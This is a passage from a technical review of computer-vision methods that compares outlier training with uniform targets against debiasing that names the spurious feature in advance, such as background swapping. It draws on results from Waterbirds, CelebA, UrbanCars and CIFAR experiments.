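| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 60.4 | 56.0 |
| ASCOOD, softmax confidence | 24.1 | 49.6 |
| ASCOOD, ODIN | 11.4 | 42.6 |

With the same detector, ASCOOD cut the error on Waterbirds by more than half but had much less effect on CelebA. Ordinary outlier exposure, with photographs of cars as the outliers, reached 33.3% on Waterbirds. Comparing this result with ASCOOD's doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers' content, because ASCOOD also standardises the activations.

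According to Regmi's supplement, the best CelebA result came from outliers made by adding random noise to portraits, while the pixel attribution method gave 46.6%. The noise covers the whole portrait, not just the hair, so the gain on CelebA cannot depend on removing only the feature that defines the class.

Regmi measured outlier detection and average accuracy but did not report worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 93.72% to 93.59% on Waterbirds and from 96.72% to 96.58% on CelebA. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model classifies birds on unusual backgrounds.

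The network could have met the uniform target just by learning to detect the damaged pixels. The detection results rule this out, because what it learned carried over to test scenes that were undamaged photographs of land and water. It may have given the scenery less weight, or it may have learned to detect whether a bird was present. Testing it on waterbirds on land would help to show which, since a network that only detects birds could still misclassify a duck in a forest as a landbird.

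The low error rates also depended on careful tuning. Although ASCOOD doesn't train on outside images, Regmi chose its settings using a validation set of outliers. Changing one of these settings from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the error on Waterbirds from 11.4% to 34.0%, and changing it to 2.5 raised it to 51.8%.

### How much of the background to keep

Regmi also made outliers by shuffling pixels, which gives a better test of whether their content matters. The rest of the method stayed the same, and only the damage to the picture changed. The table gives the percentage of empty Waterbirds scenes that the detector wrongly accepted:

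| Pixels shuffled | Chosen by attribution | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| 100% | 45.2 | 45.2 |

Shuffling every pixel destroys the lake along with the bird. Training on such pictures did much less to make the network uncertain about real lakes. Adding random noise did no better than 36.5%, which Regmi's supplement attributes to greater distortion of the background. These results support the idea that training changes how the network responds to an undesirable feature only if the outliers contain that feature.

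Attribution also outperformed random choice at every level below 100%, so the gradients must have contained some information about which pixels to destroy. With gradient addition, though, selecting the pixels made little difference. Using the whole gradient instead of the largest 10% raised the error only from 11.4% to 13.9%.

The strength of the disturbance mattered more. The detector accepted 17.3% of the empty scenes with α at 30, but 35.7% with α at 10. A weak disturbance can leave the bird recognisable. In Regmi's plots of the activations, pictures damaged with α = 1 largely overlapped with the originals, so giving them a uniform target would contradict the labels on nearly identical pictures.

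### Outliers that still show part of the object

A linear example shows why a partly visible bird is a problem. Suppose a classifier's score for "waterbird" is 2 × water + 2 × bill, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1. As in the theory of OAT, the gradient on each weight is (σ(score) − 0.5) times the feature's value, and a positive gradient reduces the weight.

| Outlier | Water | Bill | Gradient on water weight | Gradient on bill weight |
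|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Lake with a half-erased duck | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Lake with an intact duck | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The car image contains neither feature, so training on it changes neither weight. The empty lake reduces only the weight on water. The half-erased duck reduces both weights. The intact duck reduces them equally, so the classifier loses the desirable feature as fast as the undesirable one.

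Once the classifier has learned the labelled pictures, they only weakly offset the effect of the outliers. A correctly labelled duck on a lake has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98, so its gradient on each weight is about −0.018. At that point, it takes about 27 labelled ducks to offset one duck in the outlier set.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, by Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), shows how such mistakes arise. The researchers wanted to train a detector to find unusual objects on roads, so they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint objects such as penguins over cars and other familiar objects in street photographs. Sometimes the generator painted another car instead, and that car then had the label "outlier".

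To catch these errors, they used Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. For each painted region, they asked it to look for both the new object and the original one. If it found a car where there should have been a penguin, they restored the original picture and its "car" label. They restored 1,307 cars in this way, which raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. (Average precision combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.)

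Restoring a car removed a wrong label and added a correct one, and either change could have contributed to the gain. Ilyas and colleagues also trained the detector to recognise outliers as an extra class, rather than to give them uniform predictions, so the figure doesn't measure the harm uniform targets would do. But the underlying error is the same in both cases, because a familiar object is trained on as though it were an outlier.

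Having more outliers mattered much less. On one benchmark, average precision for unusual objects was 12.0% without the altered pictures, 46.4% with a quarter of them, and 48.7% with all of them.

### Training on a contaminated outlier set

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, studied contamination with uniform targets. They took half of the CIFAR training images, hid them among the outliers without their labels, and varied the share of the outlier set that was clean. The table gives the percentage of test outliers wrongly accepted, averaged over six collections:

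| Clean share of outlier set | CIFAR-10, ordinary OE | CIFAR-10, Taylor OE | CIFAR-100, ordinary OE | CIFAR-100, Taylor OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1 | 11.4 | 82.3 | 61.3 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 8.7 | 78.0 | 50.9 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 5.2 | 57.8 | 42.8 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 50.1 | 41.5 |

Without outlier training, the figures were 33.4% for CIFAR-10 and 74.7% for CIFAR-100. Ordinary outlier exposure therefore helped on CIFAR-10 even when 95% of the "outliers" were CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than no outlier training when only 5% or 10% of the outlier set was clean. Fukuda and Aizawa measured only detection, so their results don't show how much the contamination reduced classification accuracy.

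Their explanation matches the example of the duck. A trained network is usually more confident about members of its classes than about real outliers, so the hidden class members have the largest uniform-target loss and the strongest influence on training. Taylor Outlier Exposure limits that influence. It replaces −log p in the loss with the first t terms of its Taylor series around p = 1:

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)ᵗ/t

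(The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but the series for −log p has plain integers.) When p is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to −log p. When p is 0.001, −log p is 6.9, but the sum with t = 30 is about 4.0. As p approaches zero, the slope of −log p grows without limit, while the slope of the sum never exceeds t. The gradient on the logits therefore shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain of one class, so an outlier image that still contains an intact duck does little harm to training.

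This remedy could hinder the removal of undesirable features. A network that relies heavily on water may classify a picture of an empty lake as a waterbird with almost full confidence. Taylor Outlier Exposure would then treat the picture as if it contained a hidden duck and largely ignore it, even though the network has the most to learn from this outlier. Confidence alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so a developer would have to check whether the picture contains a bird.

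## Debiasing that names the unwanted feature in advance

In pre-defined debiasing, the designer decides in advance which feature the model should stop using, such as background or texture, and changes the data or the training accordingly. For example, a developer who can tell whether a picture contains a bird can not only screen outliers but also cut the bird out and paste it onto a different background, keeping the label "waterbird". *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces AutoBackSwap, a method that automates the cutting and pasting.

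### How AutoBackSwap makes new training pictures

On Waterbirds, the method has four steps:

1. A person marks where the bird is in a small sample of the training pictures. One annotator did this for 287 pictures in a little over four hours, ticking squares on a 16 by 16 grid instead of drawing exact outlines.
2. A small network learns from these marks and separates the bird from the background in every training picture.
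3. An image generator fills the hole where the bird was, which gives a complete picture of the scenery.
4. The program resizes, rotates or shifts each bird and pastes it onto a random background. The classifier trains on the result with the bird's label.

To choose a background, the program picks one of the two bird types at random, then takes the background from a random picture of that type. It needs no labels for land and water. About 95% of the pictures of each type have the matching background, so this produces roughly equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

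Swapping changes which prediction is ideal. In the earlier example of a desert animal too far away to identify, uniform targets left the ideal probability of "camel" at 0.9 if no outlier looked like the photograph. But if a program chooses backgrounds without regard to the label, the background b adds nothing once the foreground f is known:

p(y | f, b) = p(y | f)

If the speck is equally likely to be a camel or a cow, the ideal prediction is 0.5 on any background. Unlike the uniform-target objective, this objective therefore requires the classifier to ignore the background.

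This assumes that the object can be cleanly separated from its background. A rim of sand left around a camel would be moved with it and still predict its label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when Roder and Schweighofer marked every square that a bird touched, which left such rims. It fell sharply when they marked only the squares that a bird filled completely, probably because parts of birds stayed in the backgrounds. The quality of the filled-in scenery mattered less, and filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points.

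### Training without any exceptions

Of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, 240 are exceptions, in which the background does not match the type of bird. Roder and Schweighofer trained classifiers with and without these exceptions and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | With exceptions: worst group | With exceptions: average | Without exceptions: worst group | Without exceptions: average |
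|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| Retraining the final layer on balanced groups | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

The second and third methods give the exceptions more influence, so they can't help when there are none. AutoBackSwap makes its own exceptions and loses less than a point. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's 2021 method also creates altered pictures, but it requires an exact outline of every bird.

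Making new exceptions helps even when the data already contain some, because only 56 of the pictures show a waterbird on land, and a network can memorise so few. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed OAT, found that the variety of exceptions mattered more than their frequency when they trained networks on coloured digits. One network trained on batches that were half exceptions, drawn from a dataset in which 1% of the digits had an unusual colour. It reached 67.2% accuracy on a test set without the correlation. Another network reached 78.0% with only 1% exceptions in each batch, drawn from a dataset with five times as many. AutoBackSwap increases variety because it can put any of the 1,113 waterbirds on land.

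AutoBackSwap also did well on other datasets, but did not lead as consistently. In six tests with pictures of four dog breeds, it was best or tied for best among the trained classifiers on nine of twelve measures. In the easiest test, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as standard training's 89.1%. On computer-generated vehicle pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, while Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method reached 87.5%.

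"Without exceptions" describes only the training pictures. Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on the version of Waterbirds with exceptions, partly by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and reused those settings for the version without exceptions. A developer with no pictures of waterbirds on land could not have tuned the methods this way.

A designer can now also name the feature in words. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, to classify the birds and ignore the background. Without any training on Waterbirds, the model reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%. They report that this accuracy dropped significantly without the instruction.

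### Two older methods for texture

Texture can't be cut out of a picture with a mask, so Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which keeps the shapes in a picture but gives it the textures of another. When a standard network was shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on a version of ImageNet restyled in this way. As with background swapping, the unwanted feature, in this case texture, no longer predicts the label.

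Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, proposed a method called ReBias that needs no new pictures. It trains two networks together. The first sees only small patches of the picture at a time, so it can learn textures but not overall shapes. The second is the classifier that the developer wants to use, and its loss is

loss = [error on the labels] + λ × [dependence between the two networks' outputs]

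The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only when the two networks' outputs are statistically independent. The patch network is trained to predict the labels and to increase the dependence, so it keeps learning textures that the classifier still uses. For two linear models with one output each and normally distributed inputs, independence means that their weight vectors are at right angles, after allowing for correlations between the inputs.

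The designer has to think of a model that can use little except the unwanted feature, but doesn't have to list or label any textures. For videos in which the action can be guessed from the scenery, Bahng and colleagues suggest a network that cannot detect movement, and for text, one that ignores word order.

Such a model will usually pick up some desirable features too. For example, Bahng and colleagues include skin pattern among the features that define a frog, and a patch network can detect it. They do not expect the patch network to model the bias perfectly. Complete independence also conflicts with accuracy, because if texture predicts the label in the training data, the outputs of any accurate classifier will be correlated with those of the patch network. ReBias therefore has to balance independence against accuracy.

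Lee, Kim and colleagues tested ReBias on three kinds of spurious feature. They compared it with their own method, which names no feature and treats whatever a network learns most easily as the bias. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test pictures without the correlation or, for faces, with the correlation reversed:

| Task and spurious feature | Exceptions in training | Standard | ReBias | No named feature |
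|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 1% | 52.1 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, type of image corruption | 1% | 25.8 | 25.7 | 36.5 |
| Age of faces, gender | 0.5% | 56.9 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

ReBias did best on colour, which a patch network captures easily. It did not help with corruptions such as frost, and it helped only a little with gender. Naming the unwanted feature in advance therefore helped most when the method was suited to that feature.

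Even with colour, the gain may depend on the set-up. The *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction study, found that ReBias raised accuracy on unbiased digits from 48.6% to 62.0% when colour matched the label 99.7% of the time. Standard training did better when the match was between 90% and 99%, but Lee, Kim and colleagues found a gain of about 15 points at 95%.

### What each approach requires

| | Naming the feature | Outliers with uniform targets |
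|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which feature to remove, and how to isolate or alter it | Which images belong to no class but share undesirable features with the labelled data |
| Additional data or tools | Masks, restyled pictures, group labels or a deliberately limited network | A collection of unlabelled images |
| Features covered | Those the designer names | Potentially any that the outliers contain |
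| How to check success | Measure accuracy with the named feature changed | No direct check until someone chooses a feature to test |
| What can go wrong | Another shortcut takes over, or useful information disappears | The network detects outliers and keeps the feature, or loses features it needs |

The best argument for training on outliers is that some undesirable features are very hard to name. Park and colleagues point out that people may be unable to perceive them, in which case no annotator could mark them on a grid. The OAT experiments support this argument, since training on even images of house numbers and cartoon characters improved robustness without anyone identifying the patterns involved.

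Outliers also need no labels, so Park and colleagues think TAUFE is best suited to fields where labelling is expensive, such as biomedical image analysis. But naming the unwanted feature has worked well in that field. Hospitals stain tissue slides in slightly different colours, and a classifier can mistake the colour for a sign of cancer. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the stain colour during training. Accuracy on slides from new hospitals was 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried. An outlier set would have to contain similar stains to have a comparable effect, and whoever chose it would need to know that stains were the problem.

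### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A method that removes only the named feature leaves the classifier free to rely on others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, CVPR 2023) tested this with UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each feature matches the car type in 95% of pictures.

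The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when one or both features did not match, relative to its accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set:

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group robust, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group robust, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
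| Group robust, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The "group robust" rows use group distributionally robust optimisation. With labels for the background alone, this method cut the loss from unusual backgrounds by almost three quarters but more than doubled the loss from unusual objects. This makes sense because balancing the backgrounds leaves the cow as a cue that is right 95% of the time. The network still did somewhat better than the standard one when both features were unusual.

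Li and colleagues also discovered that networks had learned to associate watermarks with cardboard cartons, because many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Nobody had thought to name this shortcut. Adding the watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. This is strong evidence that designers can't list every undesirable feature in advance.

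The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with a standard final layer and by 36 points with one trained on restyled or background-swapped pictures. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is only three pictures.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. This worked well on UrbanCars, but the designer still has to list the shortcuts.

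In principle, outliers could avoid this problem. Street scenes with fire hydrants contain both of the city cues in UrbanCars, so training on them with a uniform target would discourage the model from using either. But the model could come to rely more on a cue missing from the outliers, such as a watermark, just as it did with the cow. Li and colleagues did not test any outlier method.

They did test the patch-pasting method CutMix, which doesn't require specifying the unwanted feature. It increased the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds from 15.3 to 45.0 points. Roder and Schweighofer found a similar effect on Waterbirds without exceptions, where combining CutMix with mixup and colour changes lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Yet in the OAT study, CutMix raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. A method can evidently improve both measures while making a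 classifier more dependent on the background, so OAT's gains on them are poor evidence that it reduces this dependence.

### Backgrounds worth keeping

Some backgrounds help a classifier even when the data change. Gao and colleagues study photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, in which the animals are often blurred or half hidden. The type of habitat is useful at every site because it narrows down the possible species (there are no wild elephants in Guatemala, for example), but the exact arrangement of trees in front of one camera is useless at another site.

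They analyse a linear model in which the answer depends on the animal and the habitat, with unlimited pictures from each of D cameras. If training removes all background features, the expected extra error at new sites is a constant, C, however many cameras there are. If training leaves the backgrounds alone, the extra error is at least C × (1 − D/p), where p is the number of background features and D is smaller than p. With 100 cameras and 500 features, that is at least 0.8C. If training removes only the spurious background features, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough cameras. Removing all background features is therefore a poor strategy when there are many cameras.

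To test this, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto other backgrounds in two ways. One used backgrounds from any camera. The other used only cameras that had also photographed the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. They did the same with recordings of birdsong, mixing calls into recordings either from anywhere or from the same region. The table gives the average F1 score across species, a measure that combines missed and false identifications, for new cameras and microphones:

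| Training | Wildlife photographs | Bird recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that preserve habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Swapping backgrounds while preserving the habitat worked best, but swapping them indiscriminately still achieved more than half of that improvement in both cases. Discarding useful background information hurt performance, but less than discarding the rest of the background helped.

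Gao and colleagues' rule is almost the opposite of AutoBackSwap's. On Waterbirds, Gao and colleagues' rule would paste most waterbirds back onto water and preserve the correlation that the benchmark is meant to break. The right rule depends on whether the correlation will still hold where people use the classifier. A designer who names the feature can choose the rule on that basis.

Outliers make it harder to specify which features the network should not use. A uniform target on a picture of an empty savanna discourages the network from using either the habitat or the arrangement of the trees as evidence for "elephant". The designer could leave savannas out of the outlier set, but then nothing would discourage the network from using the arrangement of the trees.

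### No direct comparison

Lee and colleagues cited ReBias and the work on restyled images as motivation for OAT, but their main experiments included neither. Park and colleagues compared TAUFE with standard training and OAT. Roder and Schweighofer, Li and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, who studied named-feature methods, did not test OAT or TAUFE. None of these studies therefore compares either outlier method with a named-feature method on the same benchmark.

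Comparing across studies can't fill this gap. Regmi's ASCOOD, which makes outliers from the training images, and AutoBackSwap both have results on Waterbirds, but Regmi reported outlier detection and average accuracy, while the case for AutoBackSwap rests on worst-group accuracy. Their average accuracies, 93.6% and 95.0%, come from different training set-ups and are poor measures of reliance on the background. It is reasonable to conclude only that background swapping has passed a direct test that has not yet been run on OAT or TAUFE.

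The closest thing to a comparison is the result for Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method. Some of its training pictures show a background with the bird removed, and the loss lowers the probability of the missing bird's class. These pictures are much like outliers that show only the background, although the target is not uniform. The method reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy without exceptions, compared with 33.4% for standard training. But it also trains on birds with altered surroundings, so the pictures without birds may not explain the improvement.

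A direct test would take little extra work, because AutoBackSwap already produces thousands of empty scenes in its third step. An experimenter could give these scenes uniform targets, train on them alongside the original bird pictures, and measure worst-group accuracy with and without the 240 exceptions. The test would be harder without the exceptions, because no labelled picture would contradict the rule that birds on water are waterbirds, and a network could satisfy the uniform targets by learning to recognise scenes with no bird in them.

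## Accuracy lost on noisy and shifted images

A classifier that learns to give every class the same probability on an empty dune might wrongly do the same on a camel in a sandstorm. Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives the ideal prediction only for images that occur in the labelled data or the outlier set, and a badly degraded photograph may occur in neither. The network's prediction then depends on how it generalises from both.

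### Two experiments that found a loss

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Their outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of small ImageNet pictures that shares no classes with CIFAR-10. They trained each network from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and gave the outliers a weight of 0.5.

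They then measured accuracy under covariate shift on three datasets. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs of the same classes from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Averaged over three runs, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these datasets by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell too, but probably by much less. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set-up and found a drop from 95.06% to 94.63% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

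Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar problem in networks trained on outliers only briefly. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs with uniform targets on outliers. For ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, they fine-tuned a smaller network for 10 epochs. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images with added random noise, and the percentage of outliers that the detector wrongly accepted.

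| Labelled data and outliers | Ordinary: standard | Ordinary: with outliers | Noisy: standard | Noisy: with outliers | Accepted: standard | Accepted: with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, downsampled ImageNet | 96.11 | 96.04 | 87.35 | 72.57 | 41.96 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 96.11 | 95.94 | 87.35 | 80.51 | 41.96 | 11.60 |
| CIFAR-100, downsampled ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.21 | 55.95 | 45.48 | 74.63 | 22.29 |
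| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 80.99 | 80.15 | 55.95 | 46.25 | 74.63 | 26.88 |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | 85.15 | 84.92 | 74.84 | 74.75 | 58.23 | 53.62 |

In the first row, accuracy on noisy images fell by almost 15 points while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed the drop.

Some of that loss may come from a contaminated outlier set. The downsampled ImageNet collection contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including dogs, frogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. With TIN-597, which has no such overlap, the loss on noisy CIFAR-10 images was less than half as large. But it was still 6.8 points, and on CIFAR-100 the two outlier sets reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

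The network lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet-200. When Zhang and colleagues tested 15 kinds of corruption, the average error fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.1%. But training on outliers also did little to improve detection. The share wrongly accepted fell by less than five points, compared with 35 points in the first row. Fine-tuning may have changed this network much less, so the result doesn't show that the problem disappears with larger and more varied images.

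Low confidence on a degraded picture is sometimes appropriate. As *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues, covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and a model should reject inputs with such artefacts instead of classifying them. But the standard network classified 87% of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so most of them were still usable.

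### Which kinds of damage mattered

Zhang and colleagues also reported the error on CIFAR-10-C for each kind of corruption. The table shows a selection, in per cent:

| Corruption | Standard | Downsampled ImageNet as outliers | TIN-597 as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Impulse noise | 44.1 | 70.9 | 56.5 |
| Glass blur | 42.4 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| Frost | 18.0 | 31.8 | 24.6 |
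| Defocus blur | 15.6 | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| Fog | 9.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Low contrast | 18.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| JPEG compression | 18.6 | 21.4 | 41.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |

The method is meant to stop networks from using backgrounds, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the lost accuracy. It could in principle lower accuracy on corrupted images, because they keep their original backgrounds and a network that still uses the desert can often identify a camel when noise hides the animal. However, defocus blur also obscures the animal while leaving the background colours largely intact, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.1 points.

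The JPEG results suggest a different explanation. With TIN-597 as outliers, the error on compressed images more than doubled, but with downsampled ImageNet it rose by less than three points. CIFAR-100 showed a similar gap, with the error rising from 44.9% to 62.9% with TIN-597 and to 48.8% with downsampled ImageNet. Perhaps the TIN-597 images contain traces of compression that the CIFAR images lack, and the networks learned to treat those traces as a sign of an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues had warned of a similar shortcut when outliers and labelled images are resized differently.

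If that is right, the network can respond to a compressed or noisy picture of a camel as it would to an outlier. This could change the predicted class as well as the confidence. In an earlier example, a unit that detected sand without an animal cancelled the sand's contribution to the camel score. If noise activates such a unit on a picture of a camel, the unit removes evidence for "camel" but leaves any mistaken evidence for "cow".

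Other results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues found losses on STL-10 and CINIC-10. All of STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as did their outliers. In the ImageNet-200 experiment, the labelled images and the outliers came from the same collection, so the network could not use processing to tell them apart, and it lost almost no accuracy. But this evidence is circumstantial. A proper test would train with the same outliers twice, once processed differently from the labelled images and once processed the same way.

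### A lower bound on the error

Zhang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call the "sensitive-robust dilemma". They prove that

error on shifted images ≥ C − √2 × [average over outliers of √(outlier loss − log K)] − 2d

The error here is the average cross-entropy, and the outlier loss is the cross-entropy with a uniform target. The outlier loss reaches its minimum, log K, when a prediction is uniform, so the square root is zero there and grows as the prediction moves away from uniform. Reducing the outlier loss therefore raises the lower bound on the error.

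The last term, d, measures how differently the network could treat shifted images and outliers. The distance between two classifiers' predictions is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the largest amount by which this distance on shifted images exceeds the distance on outliers, for any two classifiers the network could become. If d is small, two classifiers that agree on outliers must also nearly agree on shifted images.

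The proof has three steps:

1. A low outlier loss means that predictions on outliers are close to uniform.
2. If d is small, predictions on shifted images must also be close to uniform, because a classifier that is uniform everywhere would agree with this one on the outliers.
3. A nearly uniform prediction is far from the correct label, so its cross-entropy can't be very low.

The proof gives C = 1 − 2/K if every image has one certain label and the network can give uniform predictions everywhere, which it can do by setting its final weights to zero. With ten classes, C is 0.8. If the outlier loss is 0.02 above its minimum on every outlier and d is 0.1, the two subtracted terms are 0.2 each, so the average error on shifted images must be at least 0.4.

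The bound is informative only when the subtracted terms add up to less than C, because cross-entropy is never negative. With two classes, C is zero, so the bound is never informative. With ten classes, d must be below 0.4, which is hard to achieve with a flexible network. If the network can distinguish noisy photographs from outliers, it can become a classifier that labels every noisy photograph a camel, or one that labels them all cows, with the same predictions on outliers. Then d is close to 1 and the bound is about −1.2.

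Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because outliers are very diverse and some closely resemble labelled or shifted images. But d compares averages over the two whole collections, so a few similar images are not enough to make it small.

Even a strong bound would not imply lower accuracy. With ten classes, the bound on cross-entropy can reach at most 0.8. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and each of the other nine about 0.06 has this cross-entropy, yet it classifies every image correctly. The theorem describes a conflict between uncertainty on outliers and confidence on shifted images, so the loss of accuracy in the experiments needs a further cause.

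Energy-based training gives similar results. It puts no uniform target on outliers, but Zhang and colleagues argue that its gradient is strongest on the largest logit, so it also tends to flatten predictions. With TIN-597 as outliers, energy-based fine-tuning lowered accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 87.35% to 83.67%. The network remained almost as confident, as shown by the average entropy of its predictions on shifted images, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, out of a maximum of 2.30.

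### How the weight on the outliers affects the loss

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the uniform-target loss between 0.0005 and 0.5. The error on noisy images rose with every increase in the weight. Detection also improved each time, but most of the gain came with the smallest weight, and further increases mainly added errors. Without outliers, the error was 9.55% in this experiment, but the main results imply 12.65%, so only the direction of the trend is reliable.

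Bitterwolf and colleagues had also varied the weight and found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. This is compatible with the results of the noise experiments, in which ordinary accuracy also barely changed. The trend favours a very small weight for a detector, but the best weight for suppressing undesirable features is unknown because neither group measured how strongly the networks relied on any particular feature.

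### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

Lowering the weight improves accuracy but weakens detection. Zhang and colleagues proposed Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) to avoid this trade-off. It lets a network signal that an image is unfamiliar without flattening its predictions.

A DUL network outputs a positive number for each class. The probability of a class is its number divided by the total, and a larger total indicates more evidence. For example, (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second indicates much more evidence. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. This distribution is more spread out when there is less evidence, and Zhang and colleagues use the spread, or "distributional uncertainty", to detect outliers.

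They start from a network that has already learned the classes and fine-tune it with a loss that has three parts:

loss = [usual loss on labelled images] + λ × [penalty if an outlier's distributional uncertainty has not risen by a set margin] + γ × [divergence between the new and original predictions on the outlier]

The second part makes outliers easier to detect, and the third keeps the class probabilities on them as they were before fine-tuning.

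With downsampled ImageNet as outliers, DUL reached 88.01% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, slightly above the standard network's 87.35%. It wrongly accepted 5.89% of outliers, compared with 6.63% for uniform targets. Its average error over the 15 corruptions was 23.7%, almost the same as the standard network's. Under the heaviest noise, the entropy of DUL's predictions was 1.14, compared with 2.28 for a network fine-tuned without DUL, whose predictions were almost uniform.

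Adding only the third part to training with uniform targets raised accuracy on noisy images from 72.57% to 87.41%, but it also raised the share of outliers wrongly accepted from 6.63% to 29.56%. Adding it to energy-based training raised accuracy from 79.03% to 87.45%, while the share accepted rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Changing the class probabilities on outliers therefore seems to cause much of the accuracy loss under noise. A detector that relies on uniform predictions needs that change, but an energy-based detector can work without it.

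DUL is of little use against spurious features because it protects accuracy by preserving the predictions that a uniform target is supposed to correct. If the original network gave "camel" a probability of 0.79 on an empty dune, the third part of the loss penalises any departure from 0.79.

### Softer targets in place of uniform ones

Wan and colleagues also think uniform targets flatten predictions too much, but their concern is detection. A school bus belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes but looks more like a truck than a cat. A uniform target assigns both classes the same probability, and they call the result "over-softening".

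Their argument starts from the gradient on each logit, which is the class's probability minus 1/K. After a training step of size η, the difference between the logits of classes i and j changes from

zᵢ − zⱼ to (zᵢ − zⱼ) − η(pᵢ − pⱼ)

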